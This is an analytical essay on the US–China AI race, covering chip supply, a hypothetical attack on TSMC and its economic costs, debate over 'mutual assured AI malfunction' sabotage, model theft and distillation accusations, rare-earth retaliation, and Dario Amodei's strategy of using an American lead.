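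The American figure may be too high. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the world total at just over 15 million in January. At a growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, that total would have doubled by October. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 went to the United States, which would put the American stock at about 22 million by then.

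Suppose the United States has 30 million chips and China has 3 million, including those it rents. A war would first increase the American advantage, because data centres abroad would presumably cut off their Chinese customers. That would leave China with about 2 million chips and raise the ratio from 10:1 to 15:1.

After that, China could catch up only with chips from its own factories. If their output has been doubling every year, they made about half a million H100-equivalents in the past year and would make a million in the next. If the American stock stayed at 30 million, China would catch up in just under five years if output kept doubling, nearly seven years if it grew by half each year, and 28 years if it stayed at a million a year.

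Steady doubling is a generous assumption for a country at war. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 per cent in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips, which would probably be the case in a war. If Nvidia's output quadruples in those two years, Huawei's would hardly grow. The 28 years is not a literal estimate, since the United States would have built new factories long before then. American chips would also wear out, but if a tenth of them failed every year, the date in the doubling case would come only about eight months sooner.

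An attack might still cut the American advantage to about a third of what it would otherwise have been. Four years after an attack at the end of 2026, the advantage would be 5:1 if Chinese output had stayed flat, and a little under 2:1 if it had doubled every year. Rhodium Group's corresponding forecasts for 2030, under strict controls and without a war, were 17:1 and 5:1. The comparison is rough because Rhodium counts chips differently.

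### Whether the installed chips would be enough

Even with fewer new chips, the US government could concentrate existing ones on a single project. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and used roughly half of them to serve customers. In a war, the government might order developers to stop serving most customers and train models instead. It would have few owners to negotiate with, because five American companies held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Some of that compute may be outside the United States, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips by owner, not location.

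At the speed Meta probably achieved with Llama 3.1, ten million H100s could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁸ operations in 100 days, about 900 times as many as that model needed. No one has ever connected so many chips for one training run, and these are spread across data centres all over the country. Even so, America could probably still train much better models than it has now after an attack on TSMC.

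Whether those models would be decisive depends on how close American developers already were. Suppose progress depends on the amount of compute multiplied by how efficiently developers use it, and better methods double that efficiency every year. While the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, the product grows fivefold. After an attack, only better methods would still increase it, so fivefold growth would take about 2.3 years instead of one, and any remaining progress would take 2.3 times as long.

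| Time to a decisive system without an attack | Time to it after an attack | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7 months | 4 months |
| 1 year | 2 years and 4 months | 1 year and 4 months |
| 3 years | 7 years | 4 years |

The annual doubling is an assumption. Methods might improve more slowly once developers had fewer chips for experiments, but pooling chips would give them a large gain at the start, and AI that speeds up research might find better methods much faster. Still, the table shows that an attack would delay a distant system by years and a nearly finished one by only a few months.

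China would need almost five years to match the American stock of chips, even if its output doubled every year. In this model, American developers would take that long to build the decisive system only if they had been at least two years away from it when the attack came. A shorter delay would not let China catch up, but it could still help if China used the time to harden its defences or reach a deal.

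A late attack may therefore fail, which gives China a reason to strike early. But two or more years ahead, Beijing would have only a forecast to act on, and it would lose access to Taiwanese chips while its own were still poor. Doomberg instead expects Beijing to wait until China has closed the gap in AI, when control over TSMC would give it leverage over Washington. On present figures, that is a long way off. Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft told ChinaTalk that China could approach parity in AI chipmaking within a decade if it kept importing about 90 advanced lithography machines a year. By then, the United States might no longer have a lead for an attack to remove.

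### How far production has moved

Factories outside Taiwan would give the United States some new chips after an attack. TSMC's first Arizona factory has been in volume production since late 2024, according to TrendForce. TSMC has finished building the second and plans to start volume production there in the third quarter of 2027, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). TrendForce expected the second factory to make 3-nanometre chips, but Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) reports that it will make the newer 2-nanometre generation. The third factory should receive its machines in September 2027, and workers are preparing the site of the fourth, according to Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026).

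TSMC lists much larger plans for Arizona, with six chip factories, two packaging plants and a research centre. In July 2026 it promised another $100 billion for at least four more factories and additional packaging, bringing its American commitments to $265 billion (James 2026, *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*). It has also sent teams to look at sites in Texas.

Taiwan's chip industry is also growing. Observer counts nearly 20 TSMC factories and packaging plants in development around the world, 13 of them in Taiwan. One new factory in Tainan should start production in the first half of 2027 and another a year later.

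Packaging may hold America back longer than chipmaking. Thompson pointed out in January 2026 that chips made in Arizona went back to Taiwan for packaging. At the time, TSMC was still seeking permits for its first packaging plant in the state. Brown's *TSMC Unveils New A13 Process Node and CoWoS Roadmap* (2026) reports that the company now plans to open one by 2029. The American packaging company Amkor is also developing a site in Arizona and expects to finish a large second phase by the end of 2029. Morningstar's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (2026) describes how the Taiwanese town of Taibao is becoming one of the world's largest packaging centres. If an attack came before the Arizona plants opened, American companies might have finished silicon but too few places to package it into usable AI chips.

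Samsung and Intel could make some of the missing chips. Thompson wrote in Stratechery in January that both companies' main problem was a lack of customers. Moving a chip design to another manufacturer's process takes years and risks worse performance and a late product. An attack would force designers to switch, but switching would still take years. Elon Musk's planned Terafab in Texas would not help soon either. He hopes for volume production in the second half of 2028 and admits that the date is very uncertain.

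New plants in America would also need supplies from China. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*, says that over 5 per cent of the equipment and materials American chipmakers buy comes from China, and that China has about 90 per cent of the rare earths needed for chipmaking. TSMC is in early talks with suppliers about machines that use fewer rare-earth parts.

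If these dates are right, an attack in 2027 or 2028 would do far more harm to American AI than one in the early 2030s. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick worry about this window partly because Xi has told the army to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, the Communist Party holds its next congress late that year, and Taiwan and the United States both elect presidents in 2028.

### What it would cost China

Bloomberg Economics estimated the first-year loss of output from a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, and from a blockade.

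| Fall in GDP in the first year | War | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| China | 11% | 8.9% |
| United States | 6.6% | 3.2% |
| Taiwan | 40% | 12.5% |
| World | 9.6% | 5.3% |

The 40 per cent for Taiwan is an assumption based on other modern wars. The other figures come from models of chip supply, trade and financial markets. Bloomberg assumed that each crisis would last a year and that output in industries that use chips would fall as much as their chip supply. It also assumed that a war would end all trade between China and the United States, that America's allies would put tariffs of 50 per cent on Chinese goods, and that China would stop exporting its own chips. In the blockade, China and the United States would keep trading but put tariffs of 50 per cent on each other's goods.

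Some of this may be too pessimistic, because companies could draw on stockpiles and a blockade would probably end sooner than assumed. But the war estimate assumes that neither country attacks the other's homeland and that nobody uses nuclear weapons. It also leaves out the loss of Chinese minerals and magnets to American industry, and Bloomberg warns that a crash in AI shares could be worse than its model allows for.

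Bloomberg did not model missile strikes on the factories alone. The closest scenario it modelled is a blockade, in which most of the damage comes from the loss of chips. Destroying the factories would cause the same loss and make it last longer. China could therefore expect to lose several per cent of its GDP in the first year even if no other country retaliated.

Estimates from Epoch and Bloomberg are strong evidence against Thompson's claim that China would lose little. Epoch estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed as America's to a chip shortage, and Bloomberg's figures for a blockade have almost the same ratio. Bloomberg expects Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Honor to suffer because TSMC makes most of the chips they buy from Qualcomm and MediaTek. Huawei would be better protected because the export controls forced it to find other suppliers.

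An attack would also end an AI boom that earns China a lot of money. AI and other technology products made up a third of its exports by August 2026, according to *AI bust hurts Chinese stocks far more than GDP* (2026). The damage to GDP would be smaller than that share suggests, since Chinese manufacturers assemble many of these goods from imported parts and would stop buying those parts.

The risk to China most relevant to AI is losing its own chip factories. If China destroyed TSMC, SMIC would be an obvious target for reprisal and could no longer get its Western machines serviced. Every estimate above of how soon China would catch up depends on its factories continuing to run. If the United States and China both lost the factories that supply them, neither could add to its stock of chips, and the attack would have preserved the American advantage in compute at around 15:1 until the chips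 wore out.

American forces might not intervene. If they did, they could stop an invasion from succeeding, according to Bloomberg. A failed invasion would be a catastrophe for the Chinese Communist Party, which has staked its legitimacy on unification. A limited strike on the factories would carry less risk of a visible defeat, but it would kill people whom Beijing calls its compatriots. It might also give Taiwan a reason to declare independence, the outcome China most wants to prevent.

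### The silicon shield and its critics

The journalist Craig Addison popularised the phrase "silicon shield" in a 2001 book for the idea that chips could protect Taiwan. China may hold back from attacking because its economy needs the island's chips, and the United States and other countries may defend Taiwan because their economies need them too. Export controls have somewhat weakened China's reason to hold back, but much of it seems to remain, judging by Epoch's and Bloomberg's figures. The AI boom has given other countries a stronger reason to defend the island.

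But American dependence on the factories can also give China a reason to attack, as Powers-Riggs and Bresnick warned in Lawfare. Which effect is stronger depends on what China wants. It would see the factories as something to protect if it cared mainly about growth, and as a target if it feared American AI above everything else. So far it has behaved much more like a country that cares mainly about growth.

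Moving chip production to America would make Taiwan's factories a less useful target, but it would also give the United States less reason to defend the island. *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, recommends using the dependence on Taiwan's factories, while it lasts, to persuade both Americans and Beijing that stability in the Taiwan Strait is good for business.

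Many specialists doubt that chips do much to push Beijing toward war or away from it. Every Chinese leader since Mao has wanted unification, and China shelled Taiwanese-held islands in 1954 and 1958, decades before TSMC existed. According to Bloomberg's report, the most likely cause of war is a belief in Beijing that Taiwan is about to separate permanently.

If these specialists are right, Thompson has probably overstated how much American chip policy can affect the chance of war. American AI would still be in danger, because a war over Taiwan's independence would also cut off the supply of chips.

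## Sabotage, theft and retaliation short of war

Destroying TSMC would hurt China immediately but weaken American AI only over several years. Beijing has options that would hurt China less. It could sabotage American AI projects, copy American models, withhold minerals that American industry needs, or build up its own chip industry and wait. Some of these would narrow the gap or delay American developers, while others would only make Washington's controls more damaging to the United States.

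### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the best-known argument about sabotage, predicts that any great power would damage a rival's AI project before the rival could turn its lead into permanent dominance. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that has helped keep nuclear powers from attacking each other. The analogy is loose, because nuclear deterrence works by the threat of revenge, while a country following MAIM would attack first to stop a project it feared. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a defence of the idea published six months later, compares it to American efforts against Iran's nuclear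 programme.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine a ladder of increasingly serious attacks. A worried government would begin by spying to learn what its rival was building and where. It might then use insiders or hackers to secretly spoil a training run, so that the finished model performed badly. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks on the cooling or power supply of data centres. It could then fire missiles at the data centres, though Hendrycks and his colleagues think this would probably be unnecessary. At the top of the ladder, it could threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

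Actions short of war are attractive because China would lose less by taking them. In the worked example with invented numbers, a strike needed at least even odds of success to be worthwhile if China lost 40 by launching it, while a cyberattack that lost it only 8 would be worthwhile at anything better than one in ten.

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers, since a country that made a bid for monopoly would have to expect sabotage. This is hard to test. American companies keep building larger data centres and Trump talks openly of winning, which doesn't look like deterrence. Supporters can answer that nobody has yet begun a project that would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend MAIM as a policy, under which governments would discuss in advance what they would not tolerate, let each other inspect data centres,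 and avoid protecting their projects so well that a rival lost hope of stopping them.

Oscar Delaney's review, published by IAPS, breaks the prediction into three premises, each conditional on the ones above it. The last column shows the product of his estimates.

| Premise | Delaney's estimate | Chance that it and the premises above it hold |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States develops superintelligence | 70% | 70% |
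| China sabotages American AI and delays it by at least six months | 60% | 42% |
| The United States backs down to avoid a world war | 60% | 25% |

These probabilities are one analyst's judgements. The difference between the last two rows implies a 17 per cent chance that China seriously damages American AI and the United States does not back down.

### Whether Beijing would see the moment coming

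China can act in time only if it knows that an American project is about to become dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* points out that progress in AI has no moment as unmistakable as a nuclear attack. American companies could add chips and enlarge their training runs gradually, and no single step would seem worth a confrontation. They might also spread a project over many sites or put it underground. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* raises the same difficulty. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, deterrence by sabotage assumes that outsiders can detect some level of progress early enough to prevent what comes after it.

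Good spies would help China only partly. Delaney doubts that American companies can stop China from following their technical work, but he thinks predicting what a new technology will do to the balance of power is much harder than finding out how it works. He adds that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's kind of AI model can lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, the Chinese government may be focused on something else when superintelligence arrives.

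Hendrycks and Khoja respond by setting the red line at full recursive self-improvement, which they call an intelligence recursion. David Abecassis, another critic, fears that such a recursion could be over in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months or years, which would give a rival time to notice. They also expect Chinese intelligence analysts to be as alert to these developments as American ones, and note that intelligence agencies already spy on foreign technology.

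Beijing may still find it hard to tell when a company has crossed their red line, because a company that gradually hands more of its research to AI might never take a step that obviously crosses it. A government that can't tell how far its rival has got could also strike too early. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this danger but blame it on the race to superintelligence, which they say would make governments nervous with or without MAIM.

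### Whether sabotage would buy enough time

Delaney's six-month threshold is close to the present gap between the best American and Chinese models. A delay of that length might let China catch up, provided that Chinese developers kept working and the United States had not already used its lead to hold them back. This would hold even if AI were speeding up its own development, because a leader stopped for six months would resume just as the follower reached the same point.

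But it would be hard to cause a six-month delay through sabotage. A spoiled training run might delay one company by a few weeks, and several American companies are working at the frontier, so China would have to disrupt all of them or something they all depend on. Wildeford and Delaney expect companies to rebuild damaged data centres or move their training elsewhere. With some warning, companies could also train models across many sites or in well-protected ones.

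Hendrycks and Khoja think the critics overestimate how quickly companies could protect themselves. The largest data centres contain billions of dollars' worth of equipment and give off so much heat that they are hard to bury. Security at most AI companies is lax. Fixing these problems would take money and time away from research, so a company that protected itself well would fall behind one that didn't. Delaney mentions that China could also plant malicious code in an American model, or merely claim to have done so, and the Pentagon might then hesitate to use that model in war. This would postpone the military advantage without stopping the research.

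Even if sabotage reliably delayed AI projects, it might not deter countries from starting them. Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND argue that a country loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope for the best. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even then. A country determined to race would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would show others what it intended. This claim is more modest than the original one, since a slower race would still end with one country ahead.

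### Whether the threat is believable

An attack on American data centres might bring a response that China fears more than American AI. Wildeford and Delaney recall that in 2018 the first Trump administration left open the possibility of answering a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A missile strike on American soil would be much more dangerous than a cyberattack. China's leaders could reasonably choose to risk American domination in the future rather than nuclear war this year.

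Washington might not take a Chinese threat seriously. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them. He thinks gradual escalation would be more convincing, because China could begin with small attacks and leave time to negotiate. He also expects that if China were frightened enough to sabotage American AI, it would be willing to limit its own, which would make it easier for an American president to agree to a joint slowdown.

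Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM works even if nobody knows who carried out an attack, because sabotage stops the project either way. They also say that early attacks can warn a rival that it has gone too far. But an anonymous attack can't do both, because a warning is useless unless Washington knows who sent it.

They also point out that deterrence can work without precise limits. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring nuclear retaliation, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But this example helps the critics at least as much, because the same vague threat could protect data centres from sabotage. A limited, deniable cyberattack is the most believable form of sabotage, but also the least likely to delay American AI by six months.

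### Deterrence alongside chip controls

*Superintelligence Strategy* combines MAIM with controls on AI chips. It aims the controls mainly at terrorists and other rogue actors, but it also criticises selling chips to adversaries. The two policies are logically compatible, because China needs hackers and missiles to threaten a data centre, not Nvidia's chips.

In practice they work against each other. The further behind China is, the more it has to fear from an American project and the sooner it may want to sabotage one. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, agreed that two countries sure of staying close in AI would have less reason to attack each other's projects. The country that is behind also has less to fear from retaliation. If China had a twelfth of the American compute, it would have less AI to lose when Washington sabotaged its data centres in return.

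Controls may also make China's AI projects harder to monitor. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to check where chips are and to inspect each other's data centres. An American scheme for tracking Nvidia's chips would not cover Huawei's, and China has good reason to hide any smuggled chips. CSIS suggests that Beijing could disguise large clusters among aluminium smelters or near hydroelectric dams, where their electricity use would attract little notice. The United States might then learn of major Chinese advances one or two years late.

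The two policies could be reconciled by controls that kept chips away from terrorists and recorded where the rest went, but left China enough compute to stay close. Such controls would be much looser than the rule of November 2026. Those who want controls strict enough to produce a large lead cannot also count on MAIM to keep the peace, because its supporters expect such a lead to provoke an attack.

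### Stealing and imitating models

If China stole a leading American model, it would immediately close the gap between the two countries' models. A trained model's parameters, or weights, fit in a file, and anyone with the file can run the model without training it. Wildeford and Delaney thought China could very likely steal one if it wanted to. Thieves could even take models that American companies have never released. But a stolen model would not include later improvements, and China would have far fewer chips to run it on. Delaney therefore doubts that equal models would be enough to make China competitive.

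In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in a case about documents on computing systems, which are less immediately useful than weights. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026) says he stole more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets and secretly worked with two Chinese companies while at Google. His lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets and that prosecutors had not shown that he meant to benefit China. According to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), the judge afterwards threw out the counts of economic espionage and gave him a year in prison. The Justice Department has appealed against the decision to drop those counts. In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's start-up and MiraclePlus, a Chinese firm that it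 accused of funding him. MiraclePlus denies having invested in the start-up, and Beijing says China's progress in AI has nothing to do with stolen secrets.

A company can distill a rival's model through its public service, without breaking in. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts may have looked like ordinary busy customers. OpenAI made similar complaints to Congress that month. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* adds that American developers have also been accused of training on other people's data without permission.

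The American government took up the complaint in the summer. On July 22, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over large-scale covert distillation (Güldoğan, 2026, *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*). In September, the FBI and two other agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the accused companies' model development, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft*. They said the companies reach American models through a grey market of resellers. Beijing rejects these accusations as an attack on its AI industry.

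The accusations are weaker evidence of how much distillation helps Chinese AI. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much Chinese AI as a whole depends on it. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and supports the chip controls. Liu's *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the controls also help against distillation, because large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. The best available figure is the Institute for Progress's estimate that distillation closes about half the gap, but the institute is a think tank that wants strict controls.

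Distillation and theft harm American companies, but they may also make a Chinese attack less likely. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' best models. China's developers are far stronger, but the same reasoning applies to some extent. Better security would lengthen the American lead and remove one reason China can tolerate it. Delaney lists stopping short of the highest level of security at AI companies as an option for people who want MAIM to work, though it is hard to imagine an American company or government agreeing to that.

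### Rare earths

China's most effective retaliation so far has been economic. In December 2024, after the Biden administration tightened the chip controls, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. China makes 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, which is used in some chips and military equipment, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

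In April 2025, during a tariff war with Trump, China restricted exports of several rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets. American carmakers ran short within weeks, according to NDTV's *Under Cover Of Trade Truce With Trump, China Expands Economic Pressure Toolkit*. The two governments announced a truce in June. In July Washington let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked this to the agreement on magnets.

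On October 9, 2025, Beijing went much further and claimed authority over goods made outside China. Under its rules, foreign companies would have needed permission to sell products in which certain Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 per cent or more of the value. Mint's *China’s rare-earth escalation threatens trade talks* reports that technology companies would have found it extremely hard to prove that their chips and equipment fell below this limit. Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that the rules closely mirrored American ones. Beijing gave special attention to memory chips with 256 layers or more and to processors made at 14 nanometres or below, a category that includes every leading AI chip.

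Full enforcement of the rule could have done some of the same damage to American AI as a missile attack that destroyed TSMC, though Beijing could have stopped enforcing it at any time. Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a think tank, called the rule "an economic equivalent of nuclear war", but he also thought it was a bargaining tactic and didn't expect China to enforce it fully. McGuire wondered whether China could. Chipmakers use much smaller quantities of rare earths than other industries do, and small quantities ought to be easier to stockpile or smuggle.

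Trump and Xi struck the bargain three weeks later in Busan, South Korea. Trump agreed to lower some tariffs, and Xi promised to keep exporting rare earths, buy American soybeans again and act against the fentanyl trade, according to The Straits Times' *How China has expanded its economic toolkit during its trade truce* (2026). Washington also suspended for a year a new rule that would have extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a further, unwritten understanding that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions as long as China kept exporting the minerals.

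China therefore got some relief and seems to have discouraged new controls for about a year. It did not gain access to Nvidia's best chips or restore Huawei's access to TSMC. Trump approved sales of the H200 to China in December, but Nvidia's lobbying may have influenced him as much as the rare-earth threat did. That threat will also weaken as other countries open mines and refineries, so Beijing has a reason to use it sparingly and to discourage such projects. In April 2026 China gave its officials powers to investigate foreign companies accused of discriminating against Chinese supply chains, to expel people and to seize assets.

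### Beijing's answer to the November rule

The remote-access rule of November 2026 ended any understanding about new restrictions. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council told The Business Times that export controls upset China's leaders more than almost anything except perhaps Taiwan. On November 17 the Chinese Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States insisted on "going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

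A week later the same ministry made a concession. It extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until January 27, 2027, according to Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026). The suspension was about to run out, and China could have retaliated simply by letting it lapse. Around the same time, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets.

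Chinese analysts quoted by The Straits Times describe this as patience. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, said that American agencies differ in their practices and that China was giving Washington time to decide what it wanted. He said China's response would depend on how much Chinese companies suffered. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that Beijing keeps a "re-escalation switch" in case the next chip measure goes further. Xi also has reasons to avoid a crisis, since he faces a party congress in 2027 and is still purging senior officials. Trump's support for Jensen Huang may also have persuaded Xi that Trump personally favours selling chips.

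China has retaliated more readily over other disputes. In August 2026 it answered a series of American restrictions on Chinese companies with tighter export controls on drones, a security review of imported printers and copiers, and penalties for six American entities, as China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026) reported. On November 30 China imposed worldwide export controls on some advanced robots and their parts. It cited national security, and it is unclear whether the chip rule played any part. According to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*, the recent measures on both sides are likely to test the trade truce, which expires in January.

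So far, China has responded to the toughest restriction in years with protests and considerable restraint. This is some evidence against the fear that stricter controls would quickly push China towards force. It would be stronger evidence if the rule had already done serious damage, but existing data centres have until February to comply.

### Waiting and catching up

Beijing's most consistent response to the controls has been to reduce its need for American technology. In November 2025 it required new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. The next month it required chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new production lines from Chinese suppliers. Investors expect the American rule of November 2026 to help this effort. When the rule came out, shares in SMIC rose by as much as 9 per cent while those of Chinese AI developers fell.

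China's government has prepared for a long contest, according to CSIS. In 2023 it created a party commission for science and technology, and it put Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, a trained engineer, in charge of both the commission and the group that directs money to chip companies. It is also linking data centres across the country into a network that customers can draw on like an electricity grid. The network was supposed to reach 300 exaflops (3 × 10²⁰ operations a second) by 2025. CSIS estimates that the five leading American developers had about 8,840 exaflops between them in 2024, though the two totals may not count the same kind of operation. CSIS suspects that Beijing may have chosen a low target to avoid alarming Washington.

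Huawei is trying to remove American components and design software from its supply chain. In 2025 it was reportedly testing its own extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine and hoped to mass-produce chips with it by 2027. China could also try to do without such machines. It became the leading maker of electric cars without mastering petrol engines, and CSIS thinks it might do something similar with new materials or a different kind of chip. This is a gamble, because existing technology may keep improving. In the 1980s IBM and Bell Labs spent heavily on X-ray lithography because they thought ordinary optical methods were near their limit, but engineers kept improving those methods for decades.

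According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chinese policymakers care more about efficient models, wide adoption and AI in robots and other machines than about being first to AGI. A shortage of chips and capital explains part of this, but an article in American Affairs suggests that they may also have chosen these priorities because they see the competition differently. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* warns against drawing too neat a contrast with the US, because both countries' strategies have weaknesses and neither country has shown that it can spread AI through its economy well.

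Wide adoption could make the gap in models and compute matter less, even though it would not close it. If most of the benefit of AI comes from factories, hospitals and armies learning to use it, a country that is half a year behind could gain about as much as the leader. But if superintelligence arrives and proves decisive, millions of factory robots running older models would be little protection. China's strategy is therefore a bet that AI will be important but gradual, a view that its leaders' public statements also imply.

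The worked example shows how much difference a chance of catching up makes. With a 60 per cent chance of success, a strike brought China an expected gain of 48 at a cost of 40. Now let r be the chance that China will draw level peacefully. To that extent it would get what it wants anyway, so the expected gain from a strike falls to

48 × (1 − r).

Once r is greater than one in six, this is less than 40 and waiting is better. The calculation favors waiting in one respect, because it counts catching up later as no worse than being level now. But it also favors the strike by assuming that a failed one would not hurt China's chances of catching up. A war would probably cut China off from the foreign machines its chip factories need.

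Beijing can therefore wait as long as Chinese chips keep improving, American AI advances steadily and China's nuclear weapons still protect it. Rented chips, distillation and an American president willing to bargain make waiting easier. Washington is now trying to end the renting and the distillation. If it succeeds while Chinese chip production stalls, Beijing's estimate of r could fall quickly, and would fall further if American AI also began to improve itself.

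## The answer that a lead lets democracies set the terms

If China waits and the controls work, the United States will have to decide what to do with its lead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said more about this than most supporters of the controls. He wants democracies to negotiate the rules for powerful AI while they have more bargaining power, and to share the benefits with everyone, including people in China. His accounts of the plan since 2024 differ on how much China's government would have to give up.

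### Amodei's plan from 2024 to 2026

The earliest version is in Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay mostly about curing diseases and reducing poverty. He proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly, and block or delay its rivals' access to chips and chipmaking machines. The coalition would use AI to become militarily superior, and would share the benefits of AI with any country that supported its efforts to promote democracy.

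Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, an American programme begun in 1953 that gave other countries civilian nuclear technology if they promised not to make weapons with it. He expects that as more countries joined, the coalition's worst adversaries would become isolated, and that eventually they would do better to stop competing, take the benefits and avoid fighting a stronger enemy. He thinks even a temporary lead might start this process. He hopes for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the advantage they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

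In January 2025, DeepSeek's cheap and capable models led many people to ask whether the controls were pointless. Amodei answered in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls were never meant to stop a company from getting tens of thousands of chips. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. If China could not get that many, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. Since AI can help build better AI, they might then turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. In a footnote, he said the aim was to prevent China from gaining military dominance, and that China should still share in advances in science and medicine.

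The policy analyst Gregory Allen also defended the importance of chips in testimony to Congress. DeepSeek's famous training cost of about $5.6 million is based on 2.8 million chip-hours at $2 each. Allen pointed out that this figure covers only the final successful run, not the hundreds of earlier experiments.

About a week after the DeepSeek essay, Schneider asked Amodei on ChinaTalk how his hopes for humanity fit with a policy aimed at a country where a sixth of humanity lives. Amodei replied that American companies could rent their models to Chinese customers for designing cancer drugs or producing energy more efficiently, and refuse requests about hydrogen bombs or finding nuclear submarines. He thought the largest possible American lead was about two years. During that time he wanted the United States to take charge of setting up an international system for governing AI, because in the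 long run everyone would want all of AI's uses. He said the plan was not to "crush our adversaries", which he doubted would work.

*The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay, was harsher in tone. He wrote that if only one country's military had powerful AI, the other countries would be like mice at war with humans. He thought a coalition of democracies with most of the world's powerful AI could contain autocracies and limit their use of it for repression. He wanted democratic intelligence services to use AI to weaken autocracies from within. He also raised, without quite adopting, the view that people cannot accept autocracy at all once powerful AI exists.

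In February, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei whether this meant that the Chinese Communist Party could not continue to exist. Amodei said in the interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he had only been exploring the idea. He expected AI to give one country or coalition a large security advantage at some point, followed by an open or tacit negotiation about the new world order. He did not think the leader should take complete control, and he said the other side would always be catching up. But he wanted liberal democracies to negotiate from strength. He suggested that in the meantime they could sell authoritarian countries cures for diseases, but not chips or data centres.

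Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published in May 2026, describes two possible states of the AI competition between the United States and China in 2028. In one, Washington has tightened the controls and suppressed distillation, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the gap is growing. The lead attracts allies, customers and researchers, who help extend it, and Washington gains leverage over Beijing on AI governance, trade and strategic competition.

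In the other scenario, the controls stay leaky and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China gains the advantage by deploying its models faster. Its military hackers get further into other countries' infrastructure, and cheap Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries. Anthropic describes no scenario in which the United States gets its lead and China reacts with force. Its only comment on that possibility is that an overwhelming American advantage would be a "powerful deterrent to aggression".

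### What Amodei has said about Taiwan

These texts largely support Thompson's complaint that Amodei has not thought enough about an attack on Taiwan. Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that he was 90 per cent sure of getting what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He left about 5 per cent for upheavals that could delay it for a decade, such as an invasion of Taiwan in which missiles blow up all the chip factories. He treated such an invasion as bad luck and did not ask whether an American lead might cause it.

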